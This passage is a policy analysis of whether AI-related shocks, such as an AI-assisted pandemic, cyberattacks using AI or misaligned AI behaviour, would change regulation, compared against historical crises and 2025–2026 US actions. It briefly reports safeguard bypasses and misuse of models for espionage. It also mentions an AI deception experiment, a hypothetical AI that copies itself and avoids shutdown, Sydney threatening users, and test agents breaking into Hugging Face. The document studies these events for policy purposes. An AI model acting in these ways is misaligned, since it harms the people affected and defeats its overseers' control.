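The backlash criterion makes sense only for people who want to stop or sharply restrain frontier development. Most regulation of dangerous industries aims for less. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that affected policy on other technologies, reports that the Oil Pollution Act phased in double hulls for tankers. The act did not end oil shipping, and a senator could vote for double hulls without being hostile to oil.

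A supporter of mandatory testing for frontier models needs legislators to believe that a test would have caught the fault behind a shock. General hostility to AI could hurt that cause by leading companies that would have accepted testing to oppose it. Someone who wants public money for AI-based cyber defence needs people to see AI as useful. Those who want their country to build AI faster hope for a "Sputnik moment", in which people see a rival ahead and want to catch up.

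Timeliness depends on the goal too, since a ban on building something can't come late and still work, as the oil-spill law did.

The number of criteria also partly explains the researchers' pessimism. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). But with five such events, the chance that at least one met all eight would be about 60 per cent. The chances are also not independent, since a very severe disaster is more likely to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is also unclear whether an event must meet every criterion, and some of the historical cases below did not meet them all.

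### An AI-assisted pandemic

The first example people give is a pandemic that someone causes with help from AI. Its harm could be enormous, so it is a good test of whether harm is enough to change policy.

The researchers consider an AI-assisted pandemic plausible. They argue that the best AI systems already enable more people to develop a dangerous pathogen, that companies' safeguards are imperfect, and that nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone may download and modify. A pandemic would also be visceral, sudden and, to most people, unexpected. A timely policy response is more doubtful, because governments in the middle of a severe outbreak would have little attention left for AI policy, and AI research could continue almost undisturbed.

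An AI-assisted pandemic might not change AI policy, partly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began and where the 1918 influenza came from. Investigators would have to establish that a person caused the outbreak and then that AI gave that person important help. The methods epidemiologists use to trace outbreaks cannot establish the second point, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one.

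The AI company's own records might show whether its AI was used to cause the outbreak. But the company may keep only conversations that its systems flag as dangerous, and systems that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. Even with the records, investigators would have to connect them to the outbreak. A competent attacker would also avoid a service that monitors its users.

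Taking years to establish that AI contributed to a disaster can be nearly as bad as never establishing it. Leicht points out that people began to seriously discuss whether COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory only years later, after millions had died. Political attention peaks while people are dying. By the time a commission reported that AI had helped cause a pandemic, most voters would want to stop thinking about it, and AI would have advanced much further.

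Even if an attacker confessed within a week and the police found the attacker's conversations with an AI model, the reaction could still favour AI development. Researchers would probably be using AI to find treatments, and officials would want to use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a scenario in which AI companies argue that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for pandemic defence. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

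The response to COVID-19 supports part of this. Governments could have stockpiled protective equipment, monitored wastewater for new pathogens, prepared to distribute vaccines and cleaned the air in public buildings, but in the researchers' view they have done surprisingly little of this. *Will there be warning shots?* gives a clearer example. Before 2019, biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory accidents and gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more lethal or more transmissible. Even a small chance that such work had killed millions seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, but there was almost no global coordination and the subject had become more partisan.

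An AI-assisted pandemic could still change AI policy. The argument about backlash depends on people weighing the uses of AI fairly calmly, and bereaved people might not. Some useful policies also need no proof that AI was involved. For example, after any suspicious outbreak, a government could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

The events with the clearest evidence of AI's role may frighten people least. If the police stopped a plot in time, investigators could seize the attacker's computer and show exactly what an AI model had contributed. But nobody would have died, and near misses seldom hold attention for long.

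### Is a warning shot in the eye of the beholder?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot of any kind is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in one, since otherwise people would call it a disaster, so observers can see it as either a sign of worse to come or a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

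Gwern's example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. Everyone knew it could not carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft could treat them as a fault to patch. Gwern compares this to a small child who threatens to kill an adult. The adult laughs because children nearly always grow out of it, but we have no such assurance about AI.

Near misses can make people more confident. Some people conclude from the Cold War's false alarms that nuclear war was never likely, because it did not happen. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that workers had learned to ignore earlier faults because nothing bad had followed, a process called normalisation of deviance.

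This circularity also affects the eight criteria. "Visceral", "unexpected" and "backlash" describe the audience's reaction more than the event. It is nearly circular to say that a shock will change policy if it makes people hostile to AI and a policy is ready.

One remedy is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. They can still go back on their answer, but they can no longer claim that they never expected the event to matter. Even the evidence they would find most persuasive, however, may leave them far from convinced. In one study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the finding that would have moved the sceptics most was an evaluation showing that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent.

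Gwern is right that a sceptic can dismiss any near miss, but sceptics may be outvoted, since a policy change does not require everyone to draw the same conclusion. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time and released very little radiation, so an engineer could reasonably have said that the containment worked. But about 140,000 people left the area, and the US regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning.

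### Does the public have to understand first?

In a related objection, a campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. By this account, a warning shot is effective when it gives people information they already knew would confirm the danger, they recognise it quickly, and it points to something they can do.

The campaigner imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on an earlier explanation or lost interest, and some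 would be debating end-of-life care.

Experts can have the same difficulty. Many AI safety researchers had expected to treat deception by an AI model as a decisive sign of danger, but when an experiment at the AI company Anthropic found something like it, they argued about whether it was what they had meant.

*Will there be warning shots?* gives the best counterexample, although it too recommends preparing early. After the attacks of September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. A few prepared people in government were enough to bring about the change, without the public needing a correct theory of the attacks.

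This responds to the claim about public understanding, but it is not encouraging. If officials are prepared and the public is not, officials can use the shock to justify whatever policies they already wanted, and voters will struggle to notice that those policies have little to do with what caused it.

Public understanding can also develop quickly and from unexpected sources. Twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up. When officials in Pennsylvania contradicted one another, many people already had the film's story to make sense of the contradictions. This supports the campaigner's view that preparation mattered, but suggests that years of public education may not be the only way to prepare people.

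### Hopes without a plan

Leicht criticizes AI policy advocates more than the public. Leicht says they often propose measures that no legislature would pass, and when challenged they answer that a wake-up call is coming. They seldom specify which event they expect, whom it would alarm, or why those people would then support the proposal.

A clear warning can still produce the wrong response. France saw the danger from Germany in the 1930s and worked harder on the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the border, but the German army went round it in 1940.

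Leicht expects that the first big AI shock may have little to do with the problems that frontier AI specialists study. Developers have the strongest incentive to prevent the worst harms, so the shock may come from a more ordinary one. For example, a fake video of a senior official could cause a stock market panic. Congress might respond with rules for social media platforms and consult disinformation experts. After a wave of job losses, it would consult unions and employers. Specialists in frontier AI might end up with less influence than before the shock.

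One answer to Leicht's criticism is that a good proposal does not require anyone to specify the crisis in detail, which nobody can do. The oil-spill bill would have covered a spill from almost any tanker. A duty to report serious AI incidents might be similarly general. A proposal to halt frontier development is much harder to connect to an arbitrary event, so the criticism is stronger against that proposal.

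An event can also change policy on an issue it barely concerned. AI Impacts gives two examples from European opposition to genetically modified (GM) food. In the mid-1990s British scientists linked mad cow disease to illness in humans, and others cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved GM crops, but opposition to them rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets removed GM products after campaigns, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts lists both events as contributing factors, but a list doesn't provide enough evidence to show how much they contributed. If AI Impacts is right, a shock with little relevance to an issue can still help a movement that is ready to use it.

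### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Past crises allow a rough test of these ideas. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compared three of them using documents and expert interviews. They picked crises that differed in global impact and in the type of response, which was centralised in the first, informal in the second and improvised in the third.

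The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries used their existing staff, legal powers and contacts with one another to lend to banks, guarantee debts and pay for rescues. Governments could already coordinate through the G20 group of large economies, and they turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger body, the Financial Stability Board. New rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. The largest banks are now scored on how much damage their failure would cause, and those with high enough scores automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

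All the major economies suffered at the same time, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the response succeeded, but not how large the reforms were.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. The attackers exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped the spread within a day by registering a web address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation let it coordinate the response. It did much of this work through informal contacts with private companies. Afterwards the government centralised its handling of cyber emergencies.

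Little changed internationally after WannaCry, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify that states should not attack services such as hospitals. They date the United Nations' norms on state behaviour in cyberspace to 2015, two years before the attack, so WannaCry may have strengthened support for those norms but cannot have produced them.

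Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their example of failure, concluding that it left little or no durable international system for dealing with the next pandemic. Estimates of the excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed for decades and declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not compel governments to do anything. Countries chose very different policies, competed for vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak.

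That verdict is slightly too harsh, because the WHO's members revised their health regulations in 2024 and adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025. But the agreement took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement. The United States is not part of it, and the members have not yet agreed how to share pathogen samples.

Wilkinson and colleagues draw four conditions for success from these cases: the harm falls on all the major powers about equally, capable institutions already exist, people agree on what happened, and someone has the authority to act. The financial crisis met all four, so it can't show which of them mattered. We can learn a little more from the other two cases. COVID-19 harmed every major power and the WHO already existed, so neither shared harm nor an institution without real authority is enough. WannaCry led to reform in Britain even though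 its damage was very uneven, which suggests that a national government can act without the equally shared harm that an international agreement seems to need.

### Chernobyl and the ozone layer

A separate review compared nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and pandemics to learn when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. These cases were chosen because they are well documented, distinct and often cited by AI policy writers, and because the amount of cooperation that followed varied. The review found that agreement was more likely when an institution could convene states, there was clear evidence of the cause, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a solution was ready.

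Nuclear power offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. After Three Mile Island, foreign governments sent observers and asked for reports but did not sign a treaty. The radiation had stayed in Pennsylvania, and American regulators could fix the faults themselves. The US industry set up a body whose members inspected one another's plants.

Seven years later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had produced two binding conventions, one on early notice of accidents and one on assistance. The agency could move fast because it had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The scheme in which American operators inspected one another became the model for a worldwide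 association.

Whether the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan changed policy depends on whether one means treaties or national law. The accident, caused by an earthquake and tsunami, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA still existed, but internationally the accident led only to a non-binding action plan. It had large effects within countries. AI Impacts records that Japan shut down all its reactors, later reopening some, and that Germany decided to close its own for good.

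Ozone policy took longer to change. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. Then in 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

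Much of the agreement was in place before the discovery of the ozone hole. The UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later protocol, in March 1985, two months before the scientists published. AI Impacts nevertheless lists the convention among the results of the discovery. The manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, backed a strong treaty after officials including Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science. The hole probably brought the protocol forward and made it stricter, though nobody can say by how much.

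The ozone case succeeded even though it does badly on several of the eight criteria. The news of the damage was sudden, but the damage had built up slowly, and scientists had predicted depletion for a decade. There was also little need for a backlash against refrigerators, because people could keep them and change the chemical inside. Frontier AI has no such substitute at present, so a law to halt it would require people to give something up. That may be why the researchers think hostility is necessary.

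The response to Chernobyl also suggests that backlash matters more for bans than for rules about how to run an industry safely. The two conventions that followed the accident allowed every country to go on building reactors, and they did not depend on anyone turning against nuclear power. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, and that decision did depend on people turning against nuclear power.

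### The crises that changed nothing

In the following examples from AI Impacts' list, the worst events did not lead to the biggest policy changes, so the amount of harm alone does not explain which shocks change policy. AI Impacts warns that it researched some of the examples less thoroughly than others.

| Event | Harm, as AI Impacts grades it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in New York inject patients with cancer cells without consent (public in 1964) | Low to significant, local | Hearings, lawsuits and review committees at more research hospitals |
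| Researchers infect mentally ill children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, New York (public in 1971) | Low to significant, local | National Research Act of 1974, together with the next event |
| Researchers leave black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis (public in 1972) | Significant, local | National Research Act of 1974 |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | Too small to measure | Stronger safety rules, which were already tightening |
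| COVID-19, as a possible laboratory leak (2019) | Significant, global | No significant change in policy on research with viruses |

The three medical scandals are especially useful because they happened in the same country and raised the same question, whether doctors may experiment on people without their consent. The first did not lead to a national law. The second was about as severe, and Congress acted within three years. Perhaps the scandals had a cumulative effect, or perhaps Congress had changed in the meantime. We can't tell which from the list.

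A more basic weakness of all these comparisons is that people rarely study crises that changed nothing. AI Impacts set out to list events that activists had used to win policies, so successes were bound to dominate. The review of international agreements included some failures, but it drew its cases from those that AI policy writers already cite, which are mostly famous. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that no government could have ignored.

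Grouping events together can hide shocks that failed to change policy. AI Impacts gives Chernobyl and Fukushima a row each but puts every extreme weather event that activists have linked to climate change into a single row. It finds the effect of those events on climate policy unclear. If each flood and heatwave had its own row, shocks with no obvious effect would probably make up most of the list.

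Researchers who study only the shocks that led to new laws cannot tell whether having a proposal ready helped. Suppose that 100 shocks hit a country and ten lead to new laws. Researchers find that a proposal was ready beforehand in nine of those ten, and conclude that this is the key to success. If a proposal was also ready in 81 of the 90 shocks that led to nothing, the share is 90 per cent in both groups, and the proposal made no difference. If one was ready in only nine of the 90, it mattered a great deal.

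Explaining policy change by aligned interests has the same hindsight problem as Kingdon's streams. Knowing that governments signed a treaty in 1987 makes it easy to say their interests were aligned. A historian who did not know about the treaty might have predicted failure, because industry had lobbied for ten years and the American president disliked regulation.

A fairer test would start with a complete list of events of one kind, such as every tanker spill above a certain size or every serious reactor accident. For each event, researchers would record whether a policy proposal existed, who had the authority to act and how clear the cause was, before looking up what the government did. For AI, the list would have to include incidents that received only brief news coverage and led to no hearing.

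## Cyberattacks that use AI

A cyberattack that uses AI could open a policy window by disrupting a service the public depends on, such as fuel or water. A window could also open when someone discloses a hacking campaign that did little visible harm, or when a company shows that its model could carry out large-scale attacks, even though nobody has yet used it that way. In the United States, demonstrations of capability have so far changed AI policy much more than actual attacks.

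### Colonial Pipeline and the Ukrainian power grid

The usual benchmark for a disruptive cyberattack is the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which predates capable AI agents. Criminals broke into the business computers of the company, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They reached the billing systems but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself and paid $4.4 million. Drivers queued and panic-bought fuel, prices jumped, and the White House became directly involved.

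Four federal measures followed within a year, but two of them drew on earlier work.

| Measure | Date | What existed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028, on federal networks and the software agencies buy | 12 May 2021 | Much of the order, prepared after the SolarWinds hack |
| First security directive for pipelines | May 2021 | The legal power to issue it |
| Second security directive for pipelines | July 2021 | The legal power to issue it |
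| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 15 March 2022 | The main proposal, published in 2020 |

The executive order came five days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The pipeline attack may have affected the order's timing and the attention it received, but it probably had little effect on the content. The order set up a review board whose first task was to study the SolarWinds intrusions of December 2020, an espionage campaign against federal agencies.

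The pipeline directives are the attack's clearest effect. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, had relied on voluntary guidelines. Its first directive required pipeline operators to report incidents within 12 hours, and a second in July required specific protective measures. The Department of Homeland Security cited the attack when it announced the first directive. The TSA could act within three weeks because it already had the authority.

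The reporting act took longer. Negotiators dropped it from a defence bill in December 2021, and Congress passed it in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made officials worry about retaliation. The Colonial Pipeline attack, the SolarWinds hack and the invasion therefore all contributed to its passage.

All four measures put duties on possible victims, on federal agencies or on companies that sell software to the government. If the government responded to an AI-assisted attack in the same way, it would regulate water companies rather than AI developers. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a ransomware gang, is a legal business that officials can regulate.

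The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more impressive than the one that left Americans queuing for petrol. In 2015 attackers broke into three electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A year later they briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline, apparently hoping to do longer-lasting damage. These attacks alarmed security specialists but made little lasting impression on anyone else. Disruption to everyday life seems to matter more to the public than an attacker's skill. However, location may also explain the difference in reaction, because the petrol queues were in the United States and the power cuts were in Ukraine.

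### Attacks in which people used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for an espionage campaign. An AI agent had carried out most of the operation by itself, and Anthropic had only partly disrupted it. The company warned that sophisticated attacks had become substantially easier. AI's role was unusually clear because the company that made the model disclosed the attack. But the campaign caused no disruption that the public could see, and victims of espionage usually prefer to keep quiet. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but no law followed.

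A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 did more obvious harm, since the attackers obtained large amounts of private data. Investigators had good evidence that the attackers used AI coding agents, including how quickly they changed their code. This breach did not lead the US Congress to pass an AI law either. In mid-2026, the law firm Buchanan found that the only AI bill Congress had passed since January 2025 concerned deepfakes and "revenge porn".

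Unlike the espionage campaign, the attack on Minnesota's water utilities had visible effects. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted equipment at more than 30 community water systems. Braham's treatment plant went offline temporarily and the town asked residents to use less water, while Maple Plain declared a local emergency, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Most utilities switched to manual operation and kept the water running. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* adds that nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks, and that officials found no contamination.

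It is not known whether the attackers used AI. In the weeks after the attack, state and federal investigators had not confirmed it or yet named the attackers. The security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran that had attacked small water utilities before AI agents were widely available. Some AI policy writers already reasonably cite the Minnesota attack as an example of what AI-assisted attacks could do, but it isn't evidence that AI has disrupted a water supply.

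The immediate policy response had little to do with AI. On 28 July the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts in Australia, Britain and Canada published advice on isolating vital equipment from other networks, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). The four agencies had probably started writing it before the attack, which began only two days earlier. On 22 July CISA had already updated a warning about Iranian attacks on industrial equipment. Several members of Congress introduced AI bills that month, but Buchanan links this mainly to AI agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

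The cases with good evidence of AI's role caused little disruption that the public could see, and AI's role in the one visibly disruptive case is unconfirmed. They therefore don't show how Congress would respond to an attack as disruptive as the one on Colonial Pipeline if everyone knew AI had been involved.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's internal tests had found that the model could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The company offered the model to a small group of vetted organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

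On 7 April the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of major banks to the Treasury to warn them about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The model's capability was enough to prompt the warning, although no criminal had used it to attack a bank.

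This was a striking change for an administration that had repealed Joe Biden's AI safety orders and threatened to sue states that regulated AI. The Week's *AI* lists the arrival of Mythos as the first of three causes of the shift. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing on 30 April. It also reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had dismissed Anthropic's safety advocacy as fearmongering intended to shape regulation in the company's favour. The government did not have to trust Anthropic to be persuaded of what Mythos could do, because it was able to test the model itself.

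### How Executive Order 14409 came about

The administration then prepared an executive order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. By May the review had become voluntary. The White House invited company leaders to a 21 May signing ceremony but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington.

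*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, telephoned President Trump that morning to pass on the industry's objections. Some companies feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump said he did not want to endanger the US lead. Bessent and others still wanted the order, and Trump signed it on 2 June.

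The executive order was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The most significant change shortened the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

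Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

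Most of the other provisions concern defence. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and fixing software flaws. The Attorney General must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not establish that Mythos caused the order. It mentions no model or incident, only "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. The timing is better evidence. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach in the order, which puts the start around 21 April, two weeks after Bessent's meeting with the banks. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, the subject of that meeting. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's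 prominence after Mythos may explain why the Treasury, an odd choice, leads the clearinghouse.

Much of the proposal predated Mythos. The Commerce Department had already agreed with several developers to test their models before release, and Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had earlier argued for a similar "kick the tires" period. Even without Mythos, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model capable of hacking, would probably have put similar pressure on the White House soon. Mythos is therefore a good explanation for the order's timing and its focus on cybersecurity, but a weaker one for the idea of voluntary testing. The cancelled ceremony also suggests that Mythos did not make the order inevitable, since a call from one former adviser delayed the order by twelve days and might have stopped it for good.

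### The directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later a government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

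The government never published the directive, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the department most likely used a 2018 export-control law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never on this scale. As with the pipeline directives of 2021, the government could move quickly because it already had the legal power to act.

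The account of why the directive was issued comes mainly from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At the end of the month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw.

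Anthropic argued that this was no reason to withdraw a commercial product, because weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the Commerce Department has not published its own assessment. Anthropic also reported that the department's AI testing centre had examined the company's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

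Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. That suspicion is hard to dismiss without the directive's text, but two facts fit a real concern about capability somewhat better. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). And the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported method.

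Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the directive, but the directive did not apply that order, which expressly gave no power to license models. Yet when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the restrictions, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had gone from a private briefing to something close to a recall in less than three months, without any known attack using either model. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

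### Finding out that AI was involved

Leicht doubts that even a catastrophic cyberattack would create much of an opening for AI policy. An AI-assisted attack may look like an ordinary one by an unusually capable group. People would notice the blackouts and extortion first, and ask much later, if at all, how the attackers managed them. Leicht expects that by then governments will have tightened the security rules for infrastructure operators and done little about AI models.

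A government could respond to a cyberattack before investigators know whether the attackers used AI. Biden signed his cybersecurity order five days after Colonial Pipeline shut down, and the first pipeline directive came two weeks later. In early August 2026, more than a week after the attack on Minnesota, investigators had not named the attackers, let alone the tools they used.

However, AI's role in an attack can be detected. An autonomous system may work faster than any human team could, as in the Mexican breach, and a company that monitors its model may notice the misuse. Leicht suggests investing in efforts to identify AI's role in harmful events while people are still paying attention to them.

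Officials may respond to a major cyberattack before anyone has proved that it used AI. Most capable attackers will probably use AI in some form soon, so a minister could reasonably assume that it had helped with the next big attack. But that assumption could also make AI's involvement matter less. If every attack uses AI, its use will be as unremarkable as use of the internet, and people will be surprised only by exceptional damage or by an AI that needed very little human help.

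A demonstration of an AI model's capabilities, unlike a cyberattack, does not require an investigation into whether AI was responsible. This is probably one reason why Mythos affected AI policy and the attacks did not.

### More AI for defence

The government may respond to an AI-assisted attack by using more AI, even if everyone agrees that AI made the attack possible. In its November 2025 disclosure, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for cyber defence. Executive Order 14409 similarly directs CISA to expand AI-based defensive tools and, where appropriate, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use the most capable models.

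People who want to slow frontier development may see this as redirection, because public anger about AI ends up increasing demand for AI. It may still be good policy for a bank or a water company, because defenders who get a model first can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one. But nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the long run.

The defensive approach also has practical limits. Small water utilities often have little money and no dedicated security staff. Finding flaws faster does little to help them if no one installs the fixes, as WannaCry showed. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the order came without new money, so it is unclear how the government will pay for the clearinghouse or for help to local authorities. If attacks continued despite AI-based defences, the public might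 eventually stop accepting more AI as the answer.

People might also blame a foreign attacker rather than AI. If Iranian hackers used an American model to shut down a city's water supply, most of the anger would probably fall on Iran, and Congress might spend its time on sanctions or retaliation.

The June directive is the best counterexample to the redirection argument, since the government first responded to a reported weakness by restricting access to a model. But the restriction lasted 18 days and limited who could use the models, not what Anthropic could develop.

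### The likely policy response

After a disruptive attack on infrastructure, US agencies would most likely use their existing powers to issue binding security rules for the affected industry within weeks. More incident reporting and AI-based defence would probably follow. If investigators also found quickly that a particular frontier model had helped the attackers, the government would be under strong pressure to make its voluntary review mandatory.

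Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make testing mandatory before frontier models reach a broader public. The NSA's test and the review process could also become the basis for a mandatory system. Legislators would struggle to judge that system, however, because the White House decided to share its framework only with selected companies, as Forlini reported in August (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers worry that rules shaped by the largest firms will entrench those firms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). By 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner had already called it a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

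A disclosed campaign that does little visible harm will probably lead to hearings and prosecutions but no new AI law, unless there are many such disclosures. Another model with alarming capabilities is more likely to lead to private briefings, requests to delay its release and perhaps another export-control directive than to a new law, since these don't need a vote in Congress.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without an orderly process, a real attack would lead to panicked and indiscriminate rules. The Fable 5 directive came less than three weeks later, though no attack had prompted it. Anthropic objected to the directive but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a statute to set out how. Congress could still pass one before an attack, while it has time to decide who may stop a release, on what evidence, and how a developer can appeal.

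## Evidence that AI systems act against their developers' intentions

In the cyberattacks described so far, people chose the targets, but AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. Researchers call an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its developer did not intend it and would not approve of it. Many people who want AI regulation have long expected a clear case of misaligned behaviour to change politicians' minds.

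The clearest case so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI admitted within ten days that its agents were responsible, and two members of Congress introduced a bill two days later. By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response.

### Which evidence politicians act on

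Politicians learn about misaligned behaviour from laboratory tests, incidents inside a company, outsiders who suffer harm, and employees who resign or speak out.

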